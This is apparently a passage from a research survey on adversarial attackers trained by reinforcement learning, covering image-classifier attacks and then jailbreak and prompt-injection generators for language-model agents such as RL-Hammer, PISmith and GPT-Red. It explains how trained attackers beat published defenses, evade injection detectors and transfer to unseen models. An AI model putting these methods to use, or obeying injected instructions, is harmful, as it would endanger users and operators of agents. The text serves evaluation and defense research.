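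### An attack as a decision problem

At each step $t$, an agent observes a state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy $\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each action, and training adjusts the weights $\phi$ to increase the expected total reward. In an image attack, the state usually includes the current image and the target model's outputs, and an action changes some of the pixels. Each episode is an attack on one image and ends when the target model mislabels the image or the queries run out.

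The reward sets the price of distortion. In *PatchAttack* (2020), an agent places single-colored rectangles on the image one after another. For untargeted attacks, the reward is

$$r = \ln(1 - p_y) - \frac{A}{\sigma^2},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $A$ is the area that the rectangles cover. With a small $\sigma$, area is expensive, and the agent does better with small patches even if they fool the model less often. Queries can have a price too, either through an explicit penalty or through a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later then counts only $\gamma^k$ times its value, so quick successes are worth more.

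REINFORCE is a basic way to train the agent, and Jia and colleagues used it to choose PGD's settings. When an episode has many steps, the method weights each action by the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, $G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$. The target model affects the estimated gradient only through the states and rewards, which the attacker gets from queries. Backpropagation passes only through the agent's network, so the target can contain steps with no derivative.

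Training is slow if the agent is rewarded only when it succeeds. Suppose an untrained agent fools the model in one episode out of 100 and each failed episode lasts 2,000 queries. It will use about 200,000 queries before its first reward, and until then the estimated gradient is zero. Even a success gives little guidance, because it reinforces every action in the episode, including the useless ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first action in a successful 500-step episode also gets less than 1% as much credit as the last.

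An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't see any effect on the model's output from most changes to an image. Access to the output scores avoids this problem, because the attacker can reward every drop in the model's confidence. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), a paper on randomized defenses, considers attackers with different amounts of information, including those who see only the label.

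### RLAB

A group at Hewlett Packard Enterprise has developed an attack called RLAB since 2022. In the version that Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the attack divides the image into small squares, usually 2 × 2 pixels, and adds Gaussian noise to some of them. Each step works as follows:

1. The attack tests how much the probability of the correct class changes when it adds noise to each patch, or removes noise that it added earlier.
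2. It ranks the patches by these effects. The agent receives the rankings, the class probabilities, and the size of the perturbation over the last four steps.
3. The agent chooses a number $N$, up to 8. The attack adds noise to the $N + 1$ most sensitive patches and restores the $N$ patches where the noise matters least.

Restoring patches lets the attack undo earlier choices without searching through sequences of future moves. Once the model gives a wrong label, a cleanup step removes noise that isn't needed to keep the label wrong.

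The agent is a dueling deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It splits each estimate into the value of the state and the advantage of the action. This suits RLAB because the agent has only a few actions to compare. The reward is the shift in probability away from the correct class, divided by the added distortion, so a small, efficient change can receive a higher reward than a large one. For example, a change that shifts the probability by 0.02 and adds 0.01 of distortion receives a reward of 2, while one that shifts it by 0.10 and adds 0.10 of distortion receives only 1.

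*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a platform that lets users supply their own distortion filters. At each step, the agent first chooses which filter to apply if there are several, then separately chooses how many patches to distort and how many to restore. A demonstration by the same group, *Robustness and Visual Explanation for Black Box Image, Video, and ECG Signal* (2024), extends the method to video and heart recordings.

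All four filters in the 2025 paper fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 every time, but the number of queries and the size of the perturbations varied widely. Gaussian noise averaged 166 queries, with a maximum perturbation length of 4.74. Blur averaged 201 queries with a maximum length of 9.3, and brightness changes averaged 266 with a maximum of 6.94. Dead pixels averaged only 75 queries, but their maximum length was 21.16, more than four times the limit of 5 that competing attacks used.

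The next table gives the 2023 paper's average query counts for untargeted attacks. CG-Attack is a black-box method that transfers part of its search distribution from other models.

| Target | Square Attack | CG-Attack | RLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 401 | 210 | 169 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 351.9 | 139 | 132 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 142.3 | 77 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | not reported | 81.6 | 60 |

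RLAB succeeded on every image. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, the 2025 version averaged 180 queries, compared with 1,112 for Square Attack.

These figures appear to count steps, however, and each step includes a test of every patch. A 224 × 224 image has $112 \times 112 = 12{,}544$ patches of 2 × 2 pixels, so one round of tests already exceeds the reported average for a whole attack. If each tested image counts as a query, as it does for Square Attack, the 178 steps that the 2025 paper reports for ResNet-50 come to

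$$178 \times 12{,}544 \approx 2.2 \text{ million queries per image},$$

before any tests of removing noise. Sarkar and colleagues describe the tests as inexpensive because a GPU can run them in parallel. This is reasonable for developers who test their own model, but an attacker who pays for each submission to an online service would need far more queries than with Square Attack.

It is also unclear how much the agent contributes. The exhaustive tests determine which patches matter most, and the agent mainly chooses how many to change. The published ablations vary the patch size and filter strength, but do not replace the agent with a fixed or random choice of $N$.

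The group trained its agents on 80% of the validation images and tested them on the rest, so there is good evidence that the agents succeed on new images. The group attacked three architectures but did not report testing any agent on an architecture other than the one it was trained to attack.

The closest thing to a defended target was a ResNet-50 trained for five more epochs on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, RLAB produced an error rate of 97.8% on a classifier retrained with images from Square Attack and 88.6% on one retrained with images from SimBA, another random search. But this retraining was a weak defense, since SimBA produced a 99.8% error rate on the classifier retrained with Square Attack's images. The paper does not say whether the agent was trained again on the retrained classifiers, so the results are not evidence of transfer to unseen defenses.

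### Adversarial Agents

Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, gave the agent direct control over which pixels to change. In the paper's first version, from March 2025, it receives the current image, the correct label and the model's output scores. It then picks three of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values and changes each by at most 0.01. If $f(x)$ is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one, set to zero once the model is wrong, the reward is

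$$r_t = f(x_t) - f(x_{t+1}).$$

The attack submits the changed image and keeps the change only if the gap shrinks. The agent therefore gets feedback from every useful query, long before the label changes. Domico and colleagues call this version RL Max Loss and limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5. A second version, RL Min Norm, has no fixed limit and pays for distortion in the reward:

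$$r_t = c\,\big[f(x_t) - f(x_{t+1})\big] + \|x_t - x_0\|_2 - \|x_{t+1} - x_0\|_2.$$

The intermediate terms cancel when these rewards are summed over an episode. Without discounting, the total reward for a successful attack is $c f(x_0) - \|x_T - x_0\|_2$, however many queries it took. Neither reward penalizes queries directly, so the incentive to use fewer comes from the discount factor of 0.99.

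Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the agent. It collects a batch of steps, then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than a second network had predicted. For an action with advantage $A_t$ over that prediction, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\eta, 1+\eta)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

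With $\eta = 0.1$, the starting value here, the objective stops increasing once a good action is 10% more likely than it was when the batch was collected. This keeps a few lucky episodes from changing the policy too much.

The most informative comparison is with an untrained agent that follows the same keep-if-better rule. All attacks in the next table target an ordinary ResNet-50 with 95.67% clean accuracy, and the medians include only successful attacks.

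| Attack | Success, untrained | Success, trained | Median queries, untrained | Median queries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL Max Loss | 59.1% | 75.0% | 1,001 | 554 |
| RL Min Norm | 60.7% | 86.6% | 961 | 608 |

Random changes with the hand-designed rule already fooled the model on about 60% of images. Training raised that rate by 16 percentage points for RL Max Loss and 26 for RL Min Norm, and cut queries by roughly 40%. The trained RL Min Norm agents also used more distortion, which probably explains part of their gain. RL Max Loss has the same distortion limit before and after training, so its gain is better evidence of a learned strategy.

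The agents did about as well on images not used in training as on the training images. RL Max Loss succeeded on 75% of the unseen images with a median of 515 queries, and RL Min Norm succeeded on 85% with a median of 647.

Domico and colleagues also report that their agents became 13.1% more successful than Square Attack. This is the difference in percentage points between the two agents' average success rate late in training (82.2%) and Square Attack's (69.1%). Square Attack's perturbations were limited to a length of 0.40 or 0.45, while RL Max Loss could go up to 0.5 and RL Min Norm had no limit. The agents' average distortion was slightly lower (0.411 compared with 0.425), but they could use larger perturbations on difficult images, which raises the success rate.

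One of the paper's research questions is whether the attacks generalize to different victim models, but all the reported experiments use the same ResNet-50. None of the targets had a defense.

### Training queries against attack queries

Domico and colleagues trained for 5,000 episodes and do not give the total number of queries. The median per episode was 1,279 over the first 100 episodes and 831 over the last 100, averaged over the two attacks. At about 1,000 queries per episode, training takes roughly five million. Square Attack had a median of 784 queries, and the trained RL Max Loss agent had 515 on new images, a saving of 269. The number of images at which training pays off is then

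$$N^* \approx \frac{5{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{784 - 515} \approx 18{,}600.$$

That is almost twice the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The estimate is rough because it calculates totals from medians rather than means, and because the two attacks had different distortion limits. The saving is also uncertain, since the median of 831 queries late in training is higher than Square Attack's.

Training adds fewer queries if the attacker also wants adversarial versions of the training images. Square Attack would have needed about 784 queries for each of those images, so training adds about $5{,}000 \times 216 = 1.08$ million queries. The agent would save that many over about 4,000 more images.

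Domico and colleagues suggest training the agent on a local substitute model to avoid detection. This would remove most of the training queries to the target, but the agent would then have to attack a model it was not trained on, and they did not test this transfer. SEBA, the attack on control agents, also shifts queries from the attack to training, but it needs no queries during the attack.

### RIBA

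Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, avoid this overhead by training a new agent for each image and stopping as soon as it succeeds. Their attack, RIBA, therefore uses the formalism of reinforcement learning but keeps only its settings, not learned weights, from one image to the next. They tuned those settings on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

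Each episode lasts one step. The action $\delta$ is a complete perturbation, and the attack submits

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \varepsilon \tanh \delta,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

which always respects the perturbation budget. Because the next attempt starts again from the original image, the state never changes, and RIBA drops it from both of its components. The actor is just a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel value, from which the attack draws $\delta$. The critic is a small network with six hidden units that predicts the reward of a perturbation.

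RIBA builds on soft actor-critic, a method that stores past attempts and learns from them repeatedly. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times to fit the stored rewards. It then updates the actor 120 times to raise the reward the critic predicts, while keeping the distribution fairly random. The actor updates use the critic's gradient in place of the target's and need no further queries.

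The reward is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. If a perturbation raises a wrong class's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the probability increases by only 0.0009, but its logarithm increases by 2.3. On 200 CIFAR-10 images, removing the logarithm raised the average number of queries from 107 to 579, a much larger difference than the one between RIBA and Square Attack.

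The table gives each attack's success rate, followed by its mean and median queries. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

| Target | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100%, 147, 67 | 100%, 107, 50 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.2%, 239, 66 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 99.9%, 204, 102 | 100%, 311, 79 |

RIBA was clearly more efficient on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet results are mixed. On the vision transformer, its median query count was 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, but its mean was 52% higher because it needed many more queries on some images. On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed fewer queries on most images, but on the hardest 5% RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. These averages exclude failures, and RIBA failed on eight of the 1,000 images while Square Attack failed on four.

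RIBA can also submit several perturbations at once. Using batches of eight cut the average number of submissions on CIFAR-10 from 107 to 24, but raised the total number of images to about 192. This helps an attacker who faces delays or limits per submission, but not one who pays per image.

Krone and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained WideResNet from near the top of RobustBench, using 100 images that it classified correctly. RIBA and PGD with 10,000 steps each succeeded on 18% of the images, and the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 13%. RIBA used a median of 414 queries. Matching PGD would be impressive for a black-box attack, since Square Attack did worse than the gradient-based attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. But with only 100 images, each success rate has a standard error of almost four percentage points. Krone and colleagues did not run Square Attack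 or AutoAttack on this model, or report whether RIBA and PGD fooled it on the same images.

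## Networks trained to write attack text, 2024 to 2026

An image attacker can change a pixel value by any small amount. Text can't be changed this gradually, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. Researchers have nevertheless trained language models to write attacks, first by having them imitate successful attacks and later with reinforcement learning.

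The attacks are mainly jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send messages, move money or delete files. The success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the model does what the attacker wants.

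### GCG

The best-known hand-designed attack on text is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced. It appends a suffix $s$ of fixed length to a harmful request $q$ and searches for tokens that minimize

$$-\log P(t \mid q, s),$$

where $t$ is the opening of an answer that complies with the request. A model that starts this way will often continue with the rest of the answer.

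The gradient of this loss only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a token, because it measures the effect of a tiny change to the token's numerical representation and a replacement is a large change. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising single-token swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best one.

This makes the attack slow. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 640,000 possible single swaps. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that GCG takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, so a single suffix takes

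$$500 \times 512 = 256{,}000$$

runs of the model. They consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and used one on only one of the 12 defenses they studied.

### AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter

GCG looks for the lowest loss, but many of the suffixes it passes over would also have worked. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, used these by-products as training data. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a successor, they ran GCG on a set of harmful requests, kept every candidate, and used a second model to pick out those that had drawn harmful answers. They then trained a language model $\pi_\phi$ on 200 successful suffixes for each request. Training of this kind maximizes

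$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,s)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(s \mid q)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of successful pairs. The trained model amortizes the search, since it can write suffixes for a new request without running GCG again. It quickly found many that worked, on closed models as well as on open ones.

The suffixes are gibberish, like the GCG suffixes the model learned from, and a defender can screen for gibberish. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter that flags improbable text caught 85% of GCG's attacks. Imitating GCG also limits the generator to the kinds of weakness that GCG can find.

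*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov et al., 2024) removed the dependence on GCG. Training alternates between a search that improves on the suffixes the attack model currently predicts and fine-tuning the model on the improved suffixes, so the collection $\mathcal{D}$ changes as the model gets better. The method needs no gradients from the target, and the suffixes are readable text.

Once trained, AdvPrompter writes an attack in seconds, about 800 times faster than earlier optimization-based methods. As with other amortized attacks, this figure excludes training time. Paulus and colleagues also fine-tuned target models on AdvPrompter's output, which made those models more resistant to jailbreaks.

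Stronger defenses soon followed. SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes, and Wen and colleagues reported that it resisted GCG and AdvPrompter well. Its developers also released Meta SecAlign, a version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Attacks on it reportedly succeeded at most 2% of the time on several agent benchmarks.

### Learning from success and failure

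Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of successful attacks to imitate. As in the attacks on images, the target's response determines the reward. For prompt injection, the natural reward is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Learning to Inject* why a reward that measures partial progress is hard to find. A jailbreak needs only general compliance, but an injection has to trigger a specific tool call with the right parameters. Making the model more compliant doesn't necessarily bring it closer to that call.

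Wen and colleagues trained their attacker with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each goal, the attacker writes a group of $K$ injections, and a program checks whether each one led to the intended tool call. If $r_i$ is the reward of injection $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Training then updates the attacker's weights to make injections with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO uses the same clipped objective as PPO, but the group average replaces PPO's second network. If two of eight injections succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

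If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the attacker nothing. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If every injection succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of an informative group is

$$1 - (1-p)^K - p^K.$$

For groups of eight, this is 94% when $p$ is 0.3, but only 0.8% when $p$ is 0.001. The attacker therefore learns quickly from a target it can sometimes fool, but hardly at all from a well-defended one. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with no special defense, but its success rate stayed near zero against a defended version of similar size.

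### RL-Hammer

Wen and colleagues built RL-Hammer by making three changes to GRPO. The first removes the penalty that standard GRPO applies in proportion to the attacker's distance from the model it started from. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's general abilities, which an attacker doesn't need, and even a small penalty clearly lowered the reward the attacker reached.

The second change is to train on an easy and a defended target at the same time. With equal weights, fooling one earns a reward of 0.5 and fooling both earns 1. The easy target provides a reward signal early in training, and some strategies that work on it also work on the defended one. Training on the easy target first and the defended one afterward failed because the attacker had already specialized too much. The third change is to require a fixed output format, which stops the attacker from writing endless repetitive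 text.

The attacker itself started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also served as the easy target. Training used 310 goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, with eight attempts per goal and 40 passes:

$$310 \times 8 \times 40 = 99{,}200 \text{ injections}.$$

Each of these is sent to every target used in training. With two targets, all of training takes fewer model runs than GCG uses for one suffix, though each model run must generate a full response.

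The table gives success rates in percent on 100 goals not used in training. The baselines are two fixed templates, the untrained attacker and, for some targets, GCG. The last column gives the range for attackers trained on other targets and used unchanged against this one.

| Target | Best baseline | Trained on this target | Trained on other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 21 | 98 | 6 to 43 |
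| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5 | not tested | 1 to 99 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 98 | 0 to 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 92 | 0 to 7 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 72 | 0 to 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5 | 92 | 0 to 56 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 3 | 83 | 0 to 36 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 0 | 77 | 2 to 38 |

RL-Hammer's attackers did much better when trained on the target itself. An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini without GPT-5 never succeeded against GPT-5, although both models come from the same developer. The GPT-5 attacker also needed GPT-5-mini as a third target during training. Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reaches at least 80% on every target, but their table has lower figures for GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet.

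Some evidence suggests that a trained attacker can succeed against a defense it did not see in training. The attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded on 70% of goals against Meta-SecAlign-70B, although neither of its training targets used SecAlign. The 99% success rate against this model came from an attacker trained on the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B, so it shows transfer to a larger model with the same defense. Both rates were far above the 2% that SecAlign's developers reported on a different benchmark. Transfer was hard to predict, since the attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded on only 14% of goals against the 8B version.

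The baselines had a much smaller budget. The templates are not optimized for the target, and Wen and colleagues do not report how long they ran GCG. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap a hand-designed search would close with the same number of queries.

InjecAgent is also an easy setting for the attacker, because the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. On AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark in which the agent has all of its tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude-3.5-Sonnet. The better of two fixed attacks succeeded 21% and 12% of the time. When Wen and colleagues presented the attacker's tasks as direct requests from the user, the agents completed 63% and 40% of them. Much of RL-Hammer's failure rate therefore came from tasks the agents could not do.

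Wen and colleagues also trained RL-Hammer to write jailbreaks, which succeeded against the same two models 99% and 97% of the time. Jailbreak-R1, an earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning, reached 47% and 3% with up to ten attempts per request. They do not say whether Jailbreak-R1 had trained on these two models, which would have been a considerable advantage.

### Repetition and detection

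A trained attacker tends to settle on one strategy. In some runs, RL-Hammer learned to put the same text around every goal. Wen and colleagues point out that one could then save the text as a template and discard the network. Different random seeds led to different strategies, so a single run can miss weaknesses that another would find.

In one attempt to make attacks more varied, researchers added a reward for diversity. The attacker raised its diversity scores with superficial changes, such as varying capital letters or adding irrelevant questions, while the core of the attack stayed the same. OpenAI had described a similar problem in 2024, when automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. To address this, OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained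 attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers made a series of attempts at each goal and received a reward for diversity, which in the full method counted only differences in style. The tests used new goals but kept GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

Unlike GCG, RL-Hammer produces fluent text. The filter that caught 85% of GCG's attacks caught none of RL-Hammer's, while two detectors built for prompt injection caught 16% and 17%, and a language model acting as a judge caught 85%. Wen and colleagues then added the judge's verdict to the reward and retrained the attacker. None of the four detectors caught any of the new attacks, which still succeeded 97% of the time. The attacker had trained against only the judge, so its evasion of the other three detectors involved some transfer, although they had caught at most 17% of its attacks before retraining.

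### Four defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for image classifiers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12, using a trained attacker, an untrained search, a gradient attack or human attackers, depending on the defense. They used the trained attacker on four defenses.

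| Defense | How it works | Result of the trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% success |
| StruQ | trains the model to ignore instructions in data | success in every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether an input disrupts a secret test task | bypassed in every case |

Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections, including those from GCG and other attacks adapted to it. But when the trained attacker wrote the injections, the defended model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would have.

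Nasr and colleagues trained the attacker on each defense it was tested on, and gave it the part of the defense's original paper that explains how the defense works. In each session, the attacker made five attempts and saw the target's output and a score after each. It ran 32 sessions for every test case, and GRPO then updated its weights. The scores came partly from the probabilities the target assigned to the desired text, so the attacker got feedback even when an attempt failed. Using these probabilities makes rewards less sparse, but it requires more access than developers of closed models usually give.

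These results show that the defenses fail under a strong adaptive attack, but they are weaker evidence on whether the attacker has to be trained. Nasr and colleagues report results for both the gradient attack and the trained attacker on only one defense, RPO, where the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the trained attacker 98%. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, the search attack succeeded in 96% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 5% for a fixed template. This search uses a language model to revise earlier attempts without changing that model's weights. It was limited to 800 queries per case, and the successful searches needed a median of 37.

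Automated scores can also mislead. When attacking StruQ, the trained attacker repeated a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This scored highly but revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand, and warn that classifiers used to judge jailbreaks have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues' jailbreak results rely on such a classifier.

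People still did better than the search. In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Pooling many people's attempts gives them an advantage over a single run of the search. The comparison did not include the trained attacker.

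### Attackers trained by OpenAI

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to test the agent in the company's web browser. Before choosing an injection, the attacker can send drafts to a simulator, which returns the agent's actions and full reasoning. An outside attacker would have less to learn from because OpenAI does not show this reasoning to users.

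According to OpenAI, the trained attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had found. OpenAI gives no success rates and does not compare the attacker with an untrained search. The company used the attacks to train a new version of the browser agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger effort. GPT-Red trained together with a varied group of defending models, much as the image attackers of 2018 to 2022 trained with a classifier. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI used about as much computation for this as for some of its largest training runs after pretraining.

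GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios that were not in its training, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Red had trained against GPT-5.1. It also does not say how many attempts each side made or how it combined the results of different people, so the gap is hard to compare with Nasr and colleagues' finding that people did better than a search.

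In another test, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent in ten new scenarios and succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only instructed to attack. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of training, but OpenAI does not give the figures in its text. GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. It practiced on a simulation, then used the results on the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, including canceling another customer's order.

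OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A class of attack that an earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. These results measure resistance to an attacker whose output the model trained on. Image classifiers trained with a learned attacker sometimes resisted it but still failed against a different attack. Outside researchers soon tested two other models in the GPT-5.6 family.

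### Better use of rare successes

Two methods from 2026 address sparse rewards more directly than RL-Hammer does. In one, Chen and colleagues replace the 0-or-1 signal with a learned reward, based on comparisons between candidates, that distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts. Their method succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while templates never succeeded. RL-Hammer reached 99% on the same model, but the tests differed, and Chen and colleagues aimed to use fewer queries and much less access to the target's environment. They report results competitive with RL-Hammer's under those limits. Many of the finished prompts also worked on other models and tasks.

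*PISmith* (2026) keeps the simple reward and changes the update. When successes are rare, it rewards the attacker for keeping its output varied, and it gives the few successes more weight. Against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, it succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for plain GRPO. All three are learned attacks, so the comparison shows how much the training method matters, but not how well a hand-designed search would do.

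Neither extra variety nor extra weight helps if no attacks succeed. Yin and colleagues, some of whom had developed PISmith, trained it directly on GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, and its success rate stayed at zero. RL-Hammer, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its easy target, did no better.

### A sequence of harder targets

Yin and colleagues solved this by training one attacker on a series of increasingly robust models. Each stage starts with the attacker from the previous stage, which must already be able to fool the new target at least occasionally. They used PISmith for every stage, and their attacker was a small open model with four billion parameters.

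The next table shows how much the sequence matters. It gives the percentage of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The cases come from AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection tests in three areas.

| Training | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith on the target alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RL-Hammer | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, then the target | 1.4 | not reported |
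| GPT-5-nano, then the target | 87.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8 | 45.0 |

Starting with a weak target, GPT-4o-mini, helped little because almost nothing the attacker learned from it worked on Luna. The attacker needed two intermediate stages before targeting Terra. After the last stage, it also performed slightly better against Luna.

The attacker was trained only on the benchmark's GitHub tasks, which are also counted in the totals. It still succeeded on new kinds of tasks, but less often. Against Terra, its success rate was 58.3% on GitHub tasks, 45.0% on daily-life tasks and 31.7% on shopping tasks. On AgentDojo, which was not used in training, the rate was 29.9%.

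The attacker also appears to succeed repeatedly on some cases and never on many others. A single attempt against Terra succeeded 18.3% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in $1 - 0.817^{10} \approx 87\%$ of cases, almost twice the actual figure.

Yin and colleagues then used the final attacker, without further training, on six models absent from its training. The template is AgentDyn's standard attack.

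| Unseen target | Template, one attempt | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 3.6 | 49.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.0 | 21.4 | 47.3 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0 | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0.0 | 6.6 | 21.8 |

This attacker transferred much more broadly than RL-Hammer, including to GPT-6-Luna, a newer model than any it trained on. The SecOPD result is the most direct evidence about unseen defenses, since SecOPD's developers designed it to resist adaptive prompt injections. But SecOPD protects a model by training it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, so it may not count as a new kind of defense. Yin and colleagues did not test the attacker against separate detectors or against systems that restrict what an agent can do.

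Training clearly accounts for the success. Before training, the same attacker model, also with ten attempts per case, never succeeded on five of the six targets and reached 0.2% on the sixth. However, the main comparisons do not include a search attack like the one Nasr and colleagues ran. On their version of AgentDojo, that search succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini. The template also scored zero against that model, so a template's failure does not mean that every untrained attack would fail.

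More training on a new target still helps considerably. After another stage of training on Muse-Spark-1.2, the attacker's success rate with ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without further training, the retrained attacker succeeded in 73.9% of cases on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had reported was more resistant to prompt injection.

Defenders have started to evaluate their defenses against trained attackers. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents, describes a test case in which an injection asks the agent to transfer money. After 20 passes of training, RL-Hammer succeeded against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not against the defended version. Wen and colleagues had trained RL-Hammer for 40 passes. The failure is also hard to interpret because an attacker that never succeeds receives no training signal, so it cannot improve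 with more training. RL-Hammer had also scored zero against GPT-5.6-Terra, but an attacker trained through easier targets then succeeded against that model in 45% of cases.
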